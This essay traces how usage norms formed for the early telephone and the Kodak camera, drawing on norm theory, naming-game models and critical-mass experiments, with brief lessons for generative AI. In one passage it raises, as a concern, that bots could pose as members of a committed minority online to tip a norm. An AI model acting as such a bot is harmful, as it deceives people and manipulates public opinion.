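# How rules of use formed for the telephone, the camera, email and social media, and what they suggest for AI

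## What usage norms are and how they form

A usage norm is a shared, mostly unwritten expectation about how people should use a technology, which people maintain by reacting to one another's behaviour. For example, callers apologise for ringing late, and train passengers pretend not to see a neighbour's screen. Few people could say where they learned such rules, and most notice them only when somebody breaks one.

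New means of communication arrive without usage norms. The telephone, the snapshot camera, email, text messages and social media each went through a period in which users disagreed about what was polite, honest or fair, and generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound or code on request) is going through one now. Philosophers, sociologists and physicists have studied how a group gets from disagreement to a rule.

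### Norms, laws, habits and morals

A parliament enacts a law on a particular date and can later repeal it, and courts penalize people who break it. Norms are hard to change on purpose partly because there is no statute to amend, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011). People enforce norms through informal sanctions, which are penalties without legal force, such as ridicule, exclusion or loss of trust.

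Habits and personal morals are harder to tell apart from norms, because the behaviour can look identical from outside. In *Diagnosing Norms*, the opening chapter of *Norms in the Wild*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2016) separates them by asking what a person would do if everyone else stopped. Someone who charges a phone overnight would keep doing so, because the habit meets their own need. Someone convinced that secret recording is wrong would still refuse to record, even among friends who all did it. Silencing a phone in a theatre is a norm. People do it because they expect the rest of the audience to do so and to mind if they don't, and most would stop bothering in a theatre where every phone rang. The same rule can therefore be a moral matter for one person and a norm for another, and anyone campaigning to change it has to find out which it is.

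Norms depend on two kinds of belief. The descriptive norm is what people believe others do, and the injunctive norm is what people believe others approve or disapprove of. Bicchieri calls these beliefs "empirical expectations" and "normative expectations". According to *Diagnosing Norms*, a full social norm needs both, because people prefer to follow the rule on condition that they think most others follow it and that most others think they ought to. "Others" means the people who matter for the decision, whom Bicchieri calls the reference network. For a teenager's text messages, that may be thirty classmates and no adults.

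When believing that others follow a rule is enough to make people follow it, the rule is often a convention, which people follow mainly because everyone benefits from doing the same thing. Conventions need little enforcement. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on one day in September 1967, drivers had no incentive to keep left. Most rules about honesty and consideration depend on sanctions, because people often gain by breaking them. But rebuking a stranger for shouting into a phone on a train is unpleasant, so everyone in the carriage would like somebody else to do it, and often nobody does.

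When people's beliefs about what others do conflict with their beliefs about what others think one ought to do, the first seem to matter more. In a 2009 experiment by Bicchieri and Xiao, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one person decided how to divide money with another. Some participants first learned how earlier players had behaved, some learned what earlier players thought one ought to do, and some learned both. Each kind of information affected their decisions when it was given alone or when the two agreed. When the two conflicted, only information about what earlier players had done had any effect.

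People can also misjudge what others do or think. When most people do so because nobody speaks openly, the result is called pluralistic ignorance. In a 1972 study by Dawes, every landlord interviewed was willing to let a flat to an unmarried couple, yet they guessed that only half of other landlords would. Bicchieri explains that pluralistic ignorance lasts because people look to others for clues but see only their behaviour, not their opinions, and fear of ridicule keeps them quiet about their own doubts. Each then assumes that everyone else's behaviour is sincere and concludes that they alone dislike the rule.

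Publishing accurate figures on how common a behaviour is can help change it. Campaigns at American colleges told students that their peers drank less than they supposed, and Bicchieri judges this approach effective where only a false belief about others' behaviour supports the practice. Where people also fear disapproval, they have to believe both the figures and that others will change and won't punish whoever goes first.

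### Six ways a norm can form

The history of communication technologies shows the same few processes again and again, usually several at once.

- Coordination: people settle on one option because any shared option beats none.
- Analogy: people carry the rules of an older, familiar medium over to a new one.
- Instruction: companies, schools, etiquette writers or official bodies teach the rule.
- Informal sanction: people make a breach costly by mocking, excluding or distrusting whoever commits it.
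- Design: the makers of a product build it so that some conduct is easier, harder or visible to others.
- Law: a legislature, regulator or court sets the rule and the state enforces it.

Coordination is the one that researchers have worked out most exactly, and the one where the result owes least to anybody's intentions.

### Coordination and the naming game

The standard model is the naming game. The physicist Andrea Baronchelli and four colleagues set out its simplest form in 2006, in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*. Each player has a list of words for an object. At each step, a speaker and a hearer are picked at random, and the speaker says a random word from their list. If the hearer has that word too, both players drop all their other words. If not, the hearer adds it to their list.

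Suppose four people are deciding how to answer a telephone. Ann and Ben say "hello", while Cara and Dev say "ahoy". These two greetings competed when the telephone was new.

| Call | Who speaks to whom | Ann's list | Ben's list | Cara's list | Dev's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | hello | hello | ahoy | ahoy |
| 1 | Ann to Cara: "hello" (no match) | hello | hello | ahoy, hello | ahoy |
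| 2 | Cara to Dev: "ahoy" (match) | hello | hello | ahoy | ahoy |
| 3 | Dev to Ben: "ahoy" (no match) | hello | hello, ahoy | ahoy | ahoy |
| 4 | Cara to Ben: "ahoy" (match) | hello | ahoy | ahoy | ahoy |
| 5 | Ben to Ann: "ahoy" (no match) | hello, ahoy | ahoy | ahoy | ahoy |
| 6 | Dev to Ann: "ahoy" (match) | ahoy | ahoy | ahoy | ahoy |

"Ahoy" wins partly by chance. By the second call, Cara had both greetings and picked one at random. If she had said "hello", Dev would have added it, and two more calls (Ann to Cara and Ben to Dev, both with "hello") would have brought all four people to "hello".

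Under these rules, a better greeting, such as a clearer or friendlier one, is no more likely to be adopted by the whole group. If two people start with "hello" and two with "ahoy", each greeting has an even chance. If three of the four start with "hello", it has about five chances in six, and "ahoy" has about one in six. Once everyone uses the same greeting, no one can gain by switching alone, so the group keeps an inferior greeting as firmly as a good one.

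The model simplifies learning crudely, since a hearer adopts a new word after hearing it once. *A Bayesian Approach to the Naming Game Model* (2019) describes a more cautious hearer, who weighs the examples so far and may record a new one without adopting the word. People are also less mechanical than either version. In *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads*, Mohan and Biro (2026) gave pairs of people a colour-matching game that other researchers had devised for captive baboons, and found that pairs with more information took longer to form a convention. When they paired experienced players with newcomers, conventions formed faster, but the newcomers did not simply adopt the experienced players' convention.

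### Critical mass

Many settled conventions change, even though nobody gains by being the only one to abandon them. One explanation is critical mass, the share of a group that must hold firmly to a new norm before the rest switch to it. Estimates of that share had ranged from 10% in simulations to 40% in observational work on gender conventions before Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested the idea directly in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*.

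The experimenters recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In every round, the software randomly paired the members of a group and showed both partners a picture of the same face, and each typed a name for it. Players gained ten cents if the names matched and lost ten cents if they didn't. They saw only their own choice and their partner's, and did not know how large the group was. Each group still settled on a single name. The experimenters' confederates, whom the players could not tell from anyone else, then all began typing the same rival name and kept typing it until the game ended.

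In five groups the confederates made up at most 21% of the members, and the old name persisted. By the last round, an average of 6% of the ordinary players in these groups were using the new one. In each of the other five groups, where confederates made up between 25% and 31%, at least 72% of the ordinary players adopted the new name. One matched pair of groups differed by a single confederate, and only the group with the extra confederate adopted the new name.

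The experiment was small, and Centola and colleagues say that 25% is not a universal threshold. It depends on the assumptions in their model. The threshold is about 24% if simulated players choose based on their last 12 encounters, and 40% if they remember the last 100. The competing names in the experiment were equally good. In the simulations reported in *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), a minority of less than 10% is enough to change the convention when people like the new option twice as much as the old.

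There are deeper reasons to doubt that the result carries over to moral rules. Players did not care which name they gave the face, and they lost money when they failed to match. People who think it dishonest to pass off a machine's words as one's own do care which rule prevails, and they may hold out even to their own disadvantage. People on the other side can gain by breaking a rule that everyone else obeys, a temptation absent from naming tasks. Players also could not recognise a partner from one round to the next, so nobody could get a bad reputation for defying the group, which left no room for informal sanctions.

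Work on other kinds of agreement supports the caution. *Synchronising institutions and value systems* warns against generalising from drawings or words to opinions. In its simulation of how opinions spread, contact between neighbours did not by itself bring people to a shared opinion when institutions had no influence. *Evolution of language*, a study of naming at eBay, argues more broadly that most evidence on how conventions emerge comes from simulations or small laboratory groups and is hard to extend to the real world. The safest reading of the 2018 experiment is that a committed minority can overturn a convention quite suddenly, but the experiment does not show how large the minority must be to overturn a rule about honesty.

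### Where the candidates come from: Marx on telephone manners

Any word will do in the naming game, but actual rules of use are seldom so arbitrary, and the game does not explain why people consider certain rules at all. The sociologist Gary Marx (1994) took up that question in *New Telecommunications Technologies And Emergent Norms*, when answering machines, speaker phones and email still raised awkward problems of manners. He traced the etiquette of the telephone's first decades to practical need, similarity to familiar situations, and values that people already shared.

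Practical need settles some norms, such as who talks first on the telephone. In the United States it is the person who answers, while in Japan, Marx notes, it is the caller. Other norms come from likeness to something older. People argued over whether a telephone call was like a sealed letter or like a postcard that anyone may read. The comparison with a sealed letter prevailed, and calls were given the same privacy as letters. Another comparison, with confession to a priest, never caught on. As Marx saw, arguments over the right comparison are often about values, because the choice of comparison largely determines the rule. The values he names are politeness, honesty, trust and the widest possible choice for everyone involved, all based on respect for the other person's dignity.

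From these Marx drew fifteen principles for the newer devices. They include not deceiving people, not recording a communication unless the parties know and consent, not imposing costs on someone who is unaware of them or cannot control them, and reading no more of a misdirected message than is needed to discover the mistake. Another is that recipients have no duty to answer, since owning a telephone or a computer invites communication but does not oblige anyone to keep it up.

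Marx offered the list both as a prediction of the manners that would emerge and as advice about the manners that should, so a principle that fails as a prediction can still stand as advice. Marx had no survey evidence. The paper rests on examples, cartoons and the expectation that research would find these principles behind people's irritation. Marx concedes that the principles can conflict, as one of the paper's examples shows. A $14.95 gadget called Gotta Go imitated the click of a waiting call so that its owner could escape a conversation without hurting anyone's feelings. Using it followed the principle of civility but violated the principle against deceit.

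Marx did not expect manners alone to be enough. He thought law could not cover everything either, so designers should help. He praised a badge system that Olivetti was testing to track staff around a building, because anyone who used its camera to look into a colleague's office appeared on that colleague's screen.

### Three routes, and the problem of speed

Marx thought that manners would never fully catch up with constant technical change. Thirty years later, in the opinion article *Shaping new norms for AI*, Baronchelli (2024) argued that AI changes much faster than norms usually form. The article distinguishes norms that come from formal authorities such as governments, from informal institutions such as universities and scientific journals, and from spontaneous agreement among individuals. In Baronchelli's view, the speed of AI causes different problems for each.

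Governments have to write laws for AI abilities that no one can foresee. Baronchelli cites Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 as a warning. It limited self-propelled vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, required a man with a red flag to walk ahead of them, and stayed in force for 31 years. Governments also have little control over people who misuse AI in private, and they rely on the expertise of the companies they mean to regulate.

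Universities and journals can act sooner, and they have to, because students start using a new tool as soon as it appears. But they write rules for the tool as it currently works and copy one another, so the whole sector may end up with whatever the first or most prestigious institution chose, and a student may face contradictory rules during one degree.

Models and experiments suggest that spontaneous agreement tends to come after a long period in which several options compete and none is far ahead. Then one quickly takes over. Observers get little warning, and, as in the naming game, the winner need not be the best option.

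Of the six ways listed earlier, Baronchelli's scheme covers law, instruction and coordination well but says little about analogy or design, which Marx covers better. The claim about speed is plausible but imprecise. Baronchelli measures neither the pace of AI nor the pace of norms, and many norms form fast, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question whether all of them can. The harder problem may be that the choices keep changing. Evolutionary models of norms need a fixed list of options from the start, so they cannot represent the inventions AI keeps producing, which arrive partway through and make earlier compromises pointless.

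AI may also take part in the contest between norms. Language models can settle conventions among themselves, and Baronchelli points out that bots could pose as members of a committed minority online and help a movement reach its critical mass. If users grew suspicious and paid less attention to the people around them, that would not necessarily protect the old norm, because in some models of norm change, weaker social influence makes the critical mass much smaller.

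## The telephone: greetings, gossip and company lessons

Alexander Graham Bell introduced the telephone in 1876. By 1904 Americans were using about 3.3 million of them, and by 1930 almost 41% of American homes had one, according to Hagley's *On this date in 1877, inventor Thomas Edison suggested "Hello"*. During those decades, people disagreed about how to open a call, what calls were for, and who should be allowed to listen in or call a stranger. The companies that ran the exchanges spent decades teaching customers their own views on these questions. Customers accepted some lessons and ignored others, and historians still disagree about whether companies or users did more to shape telephone habits.

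### "Hello" against "ahoy"

The earliest telephones had no bell, so a caller had to shout to bring someone to the other end. On 15 August 1877 Thomas Edison wrote to T.B.A. David, who was running a demonstration in Pittsburgh, that they probably wouldn't need a call bell, since people could hear "Hello!" from 10 to 20 feet away. The letter appears in *hello* (2020), an essay on the word's history. Three days later a Pittsburgh newspaper described someone calling "Hello" into the box and a voice answering, "Hello, what do you want?" Alexander Graham Bell preferred "ahoy", a word sailors use to hail another ship.

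As in the naming game, one greeting had to become standard, and either "hello" or "ahoy" could have. People considered these two by analogy, because both were shouts for reaching somebody at a distance who might not be listening. Travellers called "halloo", a relative of "hello", to summon a ferry from across a river, according to *Early Telephone Etiquette*, a page for history teachers. "Hello" also had an advantage over "ahoy" because some Americans already greeted each other with it on land. The New York Clipper printed "Hello ole feller, how are yer?" in 1853.

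In November 1878 the telephone company in New Haven, Connecticut, issued the world's first telephone book, which listed 391 subscribers and included lessons on how to use the telephone. The company told subscribers to begin with "Hulloa" and finish with "That is all", to which the other person should reply "O.K.", according to History of Information's *The First Telephone Directory, and Later the First Telephone Book*. Nobody counted how many subscribers obeyed. The book cannot have created the greeting, because people in Pittsburgh were using it the year before. The closing formula died out, and when the Bell company ran newspaper advertisements on manners between 1916 and 1919, it recommended ending with an ordinary "Good-bye". The New Haven lessons seem to have lasted only where they matched what people were already inclined to do.

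Polite society disliked "hello". Smithsonian magazine's *Texting Isn't the First New Technology Thought to Impair Social Skills* quotes one critic who asked whether anybody would go up to the door of a house and "blurt out 'Hello! Hello! Who am I talking to?'" Telephone companies objected for a more practical reason, that the word doesn't tell callers whom they have reached. In San Francisco in 1907, the official instruction was to answer with your number, as in "Here is West 297", and the caller was supposed to give a number in return.

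Angus Hibbard, the general manager of the Chicago Telephone Company, had taken a middle position in a 1900 article, which appears in The Saturday Evening Post's *Bad Manners on the Line*. He accepted "Hello" from the person answering, provided the caller replied at once with a name and asked for the person wanted. The article's bad example is a Mr Brown, who opens with "Who is this?", gets much the same question back, and is angry by the time he reaches the man he wants.

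"Hello" outlasted all of this, and by the 1920s even the etiquette writer Emily Post accepted it. It is a forgiving convention, because a call works well enough if one person says "hello" and the other gives a number. The companies therefore could not count on confusion to make people comply. Their alternative also required the person answering to give information to an unknown caller, which probably helped "hello" survive.

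### Business or gossip

At first even the telephone's makers pictured it as a telegraph for dictated messages rather than a way to chat. In February 1877 Bell's assistant, Thomas Watson, told a New York reporter that receiving operators would probably have to learn shorthand. In trials, the speaker had generally paused after each sentence so the listener could write it down.

The sociologist Claude Fischer, author of *America Calling* (1992), thinks the industry held on to this idea for decades. In *"Gardez le contact!" L'industrie du téléphone découvre la sociabilité* (1990), he traces the companies' dislike of gossip to their assumption that people would use the telephone as they had used the telegraph. The first customers gave the companies little reason to doubt this. Of the 50 subscribers on New Haven's first list, in February 1878, only nine had the telephone at home, according to Today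 in CT History's *The World's First (& Smallest) Telephone Directory* (2026). The company's booklet that November limited subscribers to three minutes a call and two calls an hour unless the central office gave permission for more.

Pricing sustained the assumption. Many companies charged a flat fee for local service and collected tolls only on long-distance and pay-station calls, according to *When Telephone Operators were Accountants*, a paper for the Business History Conference. A half-hour chat across town therefore cost the subscriber nothing extra and earned the company nothing extra, while keeping a line busy. Growth didn't lower the cost per subscriber, as it does in most businesses, because possible connections multiplied much faster than subscribers, and companies needed more operators and more elaborate switchboards to make them.

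Several households, sometimes as many as ten, might share one "party line", and while one family talked, nobody else could call. Neighbours who wanted to use the line therefore wanted calls kept short, as the company did.

Managers felt differently about talk when they could charge a toll for it. Hibbard, who lectured businessmen about wasting time, told with obvious pleasure the story of a Chicago woman whose husband had arranged a surprise birthday call from her mother in Philadelphia. The two women wept on the line until the bill reached $15, about two-thirds of the price of a year's service in New Haven in 1878.

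Local gossip got no such sympathy. Smithsonian magazine's article mentions a telephone company manager who surveyed calls in 1909 and found that 30% were "idle gossip", lasting 7.5 minutes on average. This is one manager's count, the manager presumably decided what was idle, and somebody must have listened to the calls to sort them. But it does suggest that after thirty years of being told to be brief, many customers still ignored the instruction.

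Much of the pressure fell on women. One early critic warned against the "exchange of twaddle between foolish women", and businessmen forbade their wives to tie up the line. Women still became the telephone's main users. The historian Michéle Martin told Smithsonian magazine that the telephone was in some ways liberating, because a housebound wife could have company without keeping up appearances for visitors. Etiquette writers looked for a compromise. In a 1909 passage reprinted in Graber (2016), Rosanna Schuyler asked readers to keep long conversations for the afternoon or evening, because a butcher who couldn't get through in the morning couldn't send the meat in time for lunch.

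Companies also tried to control who could make calls. They used the word "deadheads" for people who used a telephone without subscribing, and the communication scholar Carolyn Marvin describes the dispute over them in *When Old Technologies Were New*. In 1885 the Southern Bell company cut off a subscriber in Charleston for letting deadheads use his telephone, and he sued for $5,000. The judge agreed that the contract prohibited this but held that the company should have forbidden it in writing first, and the jury awarded him one dollar.

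Druggists had the most trouble with other people using their telephones. One in Chicago complained in 1888 that customers expected him to deliver their messages, including one from a young woman who had decided not to marry and wanted her fiancé to know that the presents had to go back. He resented the work but admitted that the public now took it for granted. When the telephone company in Baltimore proposed in 1891 to charge druggists more for other people's calls, three hundred of them threatened to have their telephones taken out. The companies' better solution was the coin-operated telephone, which charged each caller a dime, so druggists no longer had to police its use.

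### The turn to selling conversation

Competition gave telephone companies a reason to court customers who wanted to chat. Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, and new rivals in Detroit and other cities cut their rates. Families there were soon renting telephones "for social purposes" and not just to call the butcher, according to an early newspaper report, *The Telephone in Social Life*. Salesmen were slower to recognize this use. A 1904 sales handbook, quoted in Small Home Gazette (2019), recommended the home telephone as a sort of servant that shopped in all weathers, ordered dinner and invited guests, but didn't promote it for chatting with them.

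By 1911 a California company was telling farmers' wives that they could not be lonely with a telephone. A 1921 Bell advertisement focused on the family gossip of a regular Thursday-night call, and a 1931 Bell sales manual warned that friendships do not last long on letters alone.

In an interview with WNYC Studios, Fischer dated AT&T's own change of mind to the 1920s and gave two causes. The company saw that the car was spreading much faster than the telephone, and that people bought cars largely for pleasure. Its old managers from the telegraph business were also giving way to people from marketing and journalism. One of the newcomers told a private conference that discouraging social calls had been like a car industry telling its customers not to drive on Sundays.

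The dates fit only loosely, since the California advertisement is earlier than the change Fischer describes, so some companies had moved sooner. The family in the 1921 advertisement were talking long distance, which normally cost extra, so Bell was praising a kind of gossip that had always made it money. The Depression must have increased the companies' interest in social calls, since more than 2.5 million households had given up their telephones by 1933 and a company losing subscribers has little reason to scold those who remain.

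Etiquette for invitations changed over the same years. In 1901 the etiquette writer Annie Randall White wrote that inviting someone to dinner by telephone was "never excusable, save among very intimate friends". Four years later the trade magazine Telephony reported that a hostess found it maddening when guests telephoned to accept or decline, particularly during the dinner itself. By the 1920s Post allowed telephoned invitations, giving only "custom" as the reason.

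### Who could listen and who could ring

Subscribers who did chat could not count on privacy. In 1877 the New York Times reported that men testing wires across Providence, Rhode Island, had overheard "the confidential conversations of hundreds of husbands and wives". The reporter was half joking, and much of Marvin's evidence has the same problem. It comes largely from electrical trade journals and popular magazines, and many of the stories are jokes or inventions. They are good evidence of what engineers and editors worried about, but not of how often such things happened.

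Some of the worry was well founded. The New Haven booklet of 1878 warned that anybody might be on the line at any time and asked subscribers to pick up the telephone only to make a call. Edison said in 1885 that the average home could not afford a telephone unless several subscribers shared a wire, and that everyone on the wire could hear whatever was said.

In a story from 1907, a couple staying with friends telephoned a neighbour to ask for their house to be locked. They heard someone lift a receiver on their ten-party line but thought nothing of it, because they heard that click so often. They came home to find that burglars had ransacked the house. A firm that sold protection against eavesdropping spread the story, so it may be embellished, but it would not have convinced readers who found the couple's reaction strange. On many party lines, listening in was evidently the descriptive norm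 even though it broke the injunctive one.

Operators were in the best position to listen. According to The Saturday Evening Post's *What The Operators Overheard in 1907*, they did so even though company rules forbade it and controlled their speech so closely that they could read out the number 2000 only as "two oh, double-oh". Schuyler warned readers in 1909 that the operator, and sometimes others, could hear everything they said, and that a good deal of country gossip got out this way. She regretted the eavesdropping and advised speakers to be discreet, but did not propose any way to stop it.

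The telephone also let strangers reach people at home. A household could judge a visitor at the front door by their face, clothes and manner, and a servant could turn them away. Admirers who would hardly have dared to speak to the New York politician Chauncey Depew in his office rang him up to praise his speeches. Another telephone user complained that a look can cut off a bore in person, but not one who is ten miles away. In 1884 a subscriber in Edinburgh protested against plans for public telephones, from which anyone with a penny could insist on a conversation with any business in the city. By 1897 many busy men were said to be keeping their names out of the directory.

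Swindlers liked the telephone for the same reason. A caller posing as Major Peabody, a well-known resident, told a clerk at a Washington hotel to pay $54.50 for a suit of clothes. The clerk paid, and discovered the fraud when the real Major Peabody came in to dinner.

### The Connecticut wiretapping law

One of these rules became law in Connecticut. A husband there noticed that his home telephone was busy whenever he called, had the line tapped, and learned that his wife was having an affair. In 1889 a New Haven court accepted the conversations as grounds for divorce. The Connecticut Telephone Company then asked the legislature to ban wiretapping, and it did, with a $500 fine.

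California had already regulated wiretapping in 1862, when the only wires to tap were telegraph wires, according to Reason's *In The Listeners, Brian Hochman Details History of Eavesdropping*. Telegraph companies had also long argued that courts should not have their messages, just as they should not have letters or what a patient tells a doctor. The company in the Connecticut case was unusually quick to turn an embarrassment into a statute. It had good reason to hurry, because customers who thought a court might hear their calls would be less willing to pay for them.

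Callers who had legal protection against jealous husbands could still have their lines tapped by the police. A 1916 inquiry in New York heard that the telephone company had never refused a police request to tap a line as long as the police said they wanted to prevent or detect crime (Pollak, 2015, *A Short History of Wiretapping*). In the 1920s, police enforcing the ban on alcohol found it easiest to listen through Bell's own exchanges, and did so despite the company's public objections, the historian Brian Hochman says in Smithsonian magazine's *A Brief History of Surveillance in America*. Neighbours who listened in on a shared line were harder to catch than wiretappers, and households had to rely on manners to stop them.

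### How the companies taught

Much of the teaching covered technique. Hibbard wanted the lips no more than an inch from the instrument and the receiver firmly against the ear. He had seen a bald man hold it to the top of his head and expect to hear. He thought the real problem was inattention, because people felt they were talking to a thing. He once connected a Boston financier with a Baltimore capitalist who kept saying he couldn't hear a word. With the financier's permission, Hibbard said clearly into the telephone, "Mr. Smith, you lie!" The capitalist heard that perfectly and had no further difficulty.

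The Bell advertisements of 1916 to 1919 brought lessons of this kind to newspaper readers across the country. Bell asked customers not to telephone with a cigar in their mouths, to say who they were at the start of a call, and to keep their temper when somebody called them by mistake. It also explained to new users that the other person could not see a smile or a gesture that would have softened their words, and that a busy signal did not mean the operator was being lazy.

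Companies backed the lessons with penalties. Electrical World reported in 1884 that any well-run exchange would cut off a subscriber caught swearing on the line. An Ohio company removed the telephones of customers who used "improper or vulgar" language. One customer sued, and the judge sided with the company on the grounds that the telephone reached into family homes and that operators deserved protection from insult. Hibbard's company in Chicago kept records of men who abused operators, and it threatened to take away repeat offenders' telephones.

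AT&T was still issuing instructions for telephone users around 1950, including a booklet called *You and Your Telephone*, one of many such guides in the library at Hagley. Each generation had to learn to use the telephone, but a company may also repeat a lesson because people ignore it, so the number of lessons cannot show how well they worked.

### Who trained whom

Fischer argues that consumers alone turned the telephone into a way to socialize, against the resistance of the industry and its salesmen. The strongest support is that the companies reversed their position and one of their executives admitted the mistake. Fischer also drew on company documents, statistical analysis of census and voter records, and case studies of three towns in northern California. Reed (2000), in *Book Review*, found the sampling questionable in places and the comparison with the car strained, but thought the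 evidence supported Fischer's main theme.

Women who kept talking in spite of the ridicule provided the demand for long calls, but they did not change the rule alone. Companies weakened their own rule by choosing a flat local rate, which let people chat for a long time at no extra charge. Competitors lowered the price of a home telephone, and new executives decided to sell what the old ones had discouraged.

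*Disciplining Telephone Users*, another Business History Conference paper, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the years from 1880 to 1920. It grants that many people flouted the companies' rules, but argues that advertising, printed instructions and correction by operators together largely succeeded. By the 1920s Americans answered promptly, followed set scripts and completed their calls with predictable efficiency. On this account, Fischer's word "etiquette" hides the larger change, as people came to accept the companies' idea that good communication was quick, economical and under the individual's control.

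This reading fits the rules of technique and courtesy well. A customer who spoke clearly into the mouthpiece got a better call, and the company saved an operator's time. Companies could also detect customers swearing at operators and had an effective penalty for it. But the paper's evidence is mainly about what companies taught. Millions of people were also learning by making calls, and without comparing places that received the lessons with places that didn't, nobody can tell how much of the improvement the companies caused.

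So the two accounts can both be right about different rules. Companies mostly got their way where users gained by going along or where a breach was easy to catch. They failed to control the length and purpose of calls, where customers wanted the opposite and the flat rate removed any penalty. "Hello" supports Fischer's account, since users kept it against official advice, but much less was at stake.

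The hardest test for either account is a rule that benefited the company but burdened the user. The best example is probably the rule of answering every ring, which is convenient for the caller but interrupts the person at home. In 1899 a New York society woman described jumping out of bed to reach the telephone in her husband's dressing room and falling in the dark into a half-full bath. She then stood wet and shivering for ten minutes, chatting with a party of friends at a club.

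The story certainly shows discipline, but it predates Bell's newspaper campaign by seventeen years, and it was her friends who kept her on the line. She seems to have treated the ring like a caller at the door. Marx's principle that nobody has a duty to answer would have spared her the trouble with the bath, and so would the much later habit of texting before calling.

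## The snapshot camera: from "Kodak fiends" to privacy law and camera glasses

Either person on a telephone call can hang up, but someone photographed with a small, quick camera may not know that a picture is being taken. The snapshot camera therefore raised the question of what people owe to somebody who is unaware of taking part. Telephone manners had barely addressed this.

This seldom came up in the first fifty years of photography, because cameras were bulky and exposures slow. People who wanted a portrait went to a studio and sat for it. By 1850 Americans were spending $8 million to $12 million a year on portraits, which made up 95% of all photographs, according to *Kodak Camera* (Lake, 2019).

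George Eastman's Kodak of 1888 was a box camera loaded with flexible roll film. The owner pressed a button to take each picture and, when the film was full, posted the whole camera to the factory, where Eastman's staff developed and printed the pictures and put in a new roll. Other makers already sold hand-held cameras that could catch a moving subject, but most of their owners needed a darkroom and some knowledge of chemistry. The Kodak removed the need for both. It was still expensive at first, at $25, which was more than two weeks' pay for an average American worker.

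Kodak's camera sales passed 100,000 by 1896, according to History News Network's *Privacy Was Doomed by Imagining it as Property*, and 1.2 million by 1905, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How the Rise of the Camera Launched a Fight*. The Smithsonian article also says Kodak had by then persuaded nearly a third of Americans to take up photography, which seems too high for 1.2 million cameras in a country of more than 80 million people.

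### What gave offence

Many complaints were about men photographing women. Advertisements compared photography to hunting and often showed men taking "shots" of women who hadn't noticed them. In 1889 the New York Times described the young man who asks a woman for her picture, is refused, and then tries to catch her off guard "just out of spite".

Robert Mensel used the hunting image in the title of his history of the period, "Kodakers Lying in Wait". History News Network quotes his judgment that many people felt "a profound sense of exposure and violation". Mensel traces the feeling to people discovering that somebody had taken their picture, that a shop was displaying or selling it, or that an advertiser was using it. Nobody surveyed the people in the pictures, so how many felt this way is a guess. His list combines two complaints that the law would later separate, one about taking a picture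 and the other about what happens to it afterwards.

There was plenty of money in selling portraits of strangers. Americans collected them, buying them in dry goods stores, from vending machines and in packets of cigarettes. Advertisers particularly wanted pictures of respectable-looking women. No trade in models or stock photographs existed yet, so they bought portraits from studio photographers without asking the sitters.

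Elizabeth Peck, an Iowa widow who never drank, had her portrait taken in 1904. Newspapers across the country later printed it as a picture of "Mrs. A. Schuman", a nurse who recommended Duffy's Pure Malt Whiskey to her patients. Some photographers went further and altered the images. In the year the Kodak went on sale, the anti-obscenity campaigner Anthony Comstock arrested an amateur photographer for selling pictures that combined the heads of "innocent women" with other women's naked bodies.

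### Ridicule, bans and notes in a studio's books

People mocked amateur photographers before the Kodak existed. *The picturesque slum*, a draft essay on British street photography, quotes a column from the American magazine Life, reprinted by a British photography journal in 1886, that called the amateur "a terror in the land". The joke was about an apparently headless man under a cloth, propped against a tripod and spoiling every view, who was at least easy to see. By December 1890 the Hawaiian Gazette was complaining about a very different figure, the "Kodak fiend", who was "merciless and omnipresent". Weinstein (2012) reproduces the passage in *The Kodak Fiend*.

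The nickname was still in use in 1908, the date of a picture called *The Kodak Fiend* in the New York Public Library's collection. In those twenty years sales had gone from nothing to well over a million, so ridicule evidently did little to put off buyers. It may have made some of them more considerate, but in 1900 the Ladies' Home Journal regretted that the etiquette of the "kodaker" had not kept up with the camera, and that some people found it hard to understand why anyone would object to a stranger's snapshot.

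A few objectors did more than complain. Reginald Vanderbilt, of the wealthy railway family, reportedly horsewhipped a man for photographing him without permission. Popular histories of Kodak also describe a seaside resort that posted a notice forbidding Kodaks on the beach, and a ban at the Washington Monument. These stories show that the owners of a place could make a rule where polite opinion had failed to, but not how many did.

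Informal sanctions were weak partly because the people who disapproved were often not those whose opinion the photographer valued. Newspapers warned readers about "deadly little boxes" but paid twice as much for pictures of famous people caught unawares as for studio portraits. Photography magazines praised unposed pictures and taught readers how to take them. A writer in Amateur Photographer in 1902 advised anyone photographing slums to dress "quite commonplace", so that the residents would not notice and spoil the picture. In Bicchieri's terms, the hobbyist's reference network was other hobbyists.

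The same writer complained about residents who did notice him. A mother who saw him about to photograph her grubby children would hurry them indoors, then send them out again with clean pinafores and washed faces to stand in a straight line. He thought this ruined the shot, but seeing the camera in time had let her decide how her children would look in the photograph.

Studio customers could sometimes make such decisions too, if they knew how the business worked. Studios usually kept the negatives, displayed the best portraits and sold copies. In 1859 a London photographer put portraits of a neighbouring shopkeeper's wife in his showcase and ignored requests to take them down. When the shopkeeper destroyed two of them, the photographer sued him and won.

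From the 1870s, some clients of William Notman, who ran a large studio in Montreal, had restrictions on photographs written into its books. A member of staff wrote "None to be sold except to the family" beside the 1874 portrait of a Miss Molson, who came from a rich brewing and banking family. Priests, nuns and a surgeon who sent patients to be photographed obtained similar notes. Such notes were rare in a studio that took 14,000 photographs in 1873, and most of the people who got them had money or standing. Everyone else had to rely on the photographer's discretion.

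### What Kodak taught

By the end of the century Eastman's company was spending $750,000 a year on advertising, a record at the time. Bell taught its customers manners partly because careless callers wasted operators' time. Kodak had no similar reason to correct rude photographers, since they used as much film as polite ones. With its slogan, "You press the button, we do the rest", Kodak promised owners that they only had to think about pressing the button.

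In 1900 Kodak brought out the Brownie, a cardboard box camera that cost one dollar. It took its name from the elves in Palmer Cox's popular children's stories. Advertisements promised that any schoolboy or schoolgirl could make good pictures with it, and the company set up a Brownie club for children that held photography competitions. Later advertising focused on babies, holidays and family albums.

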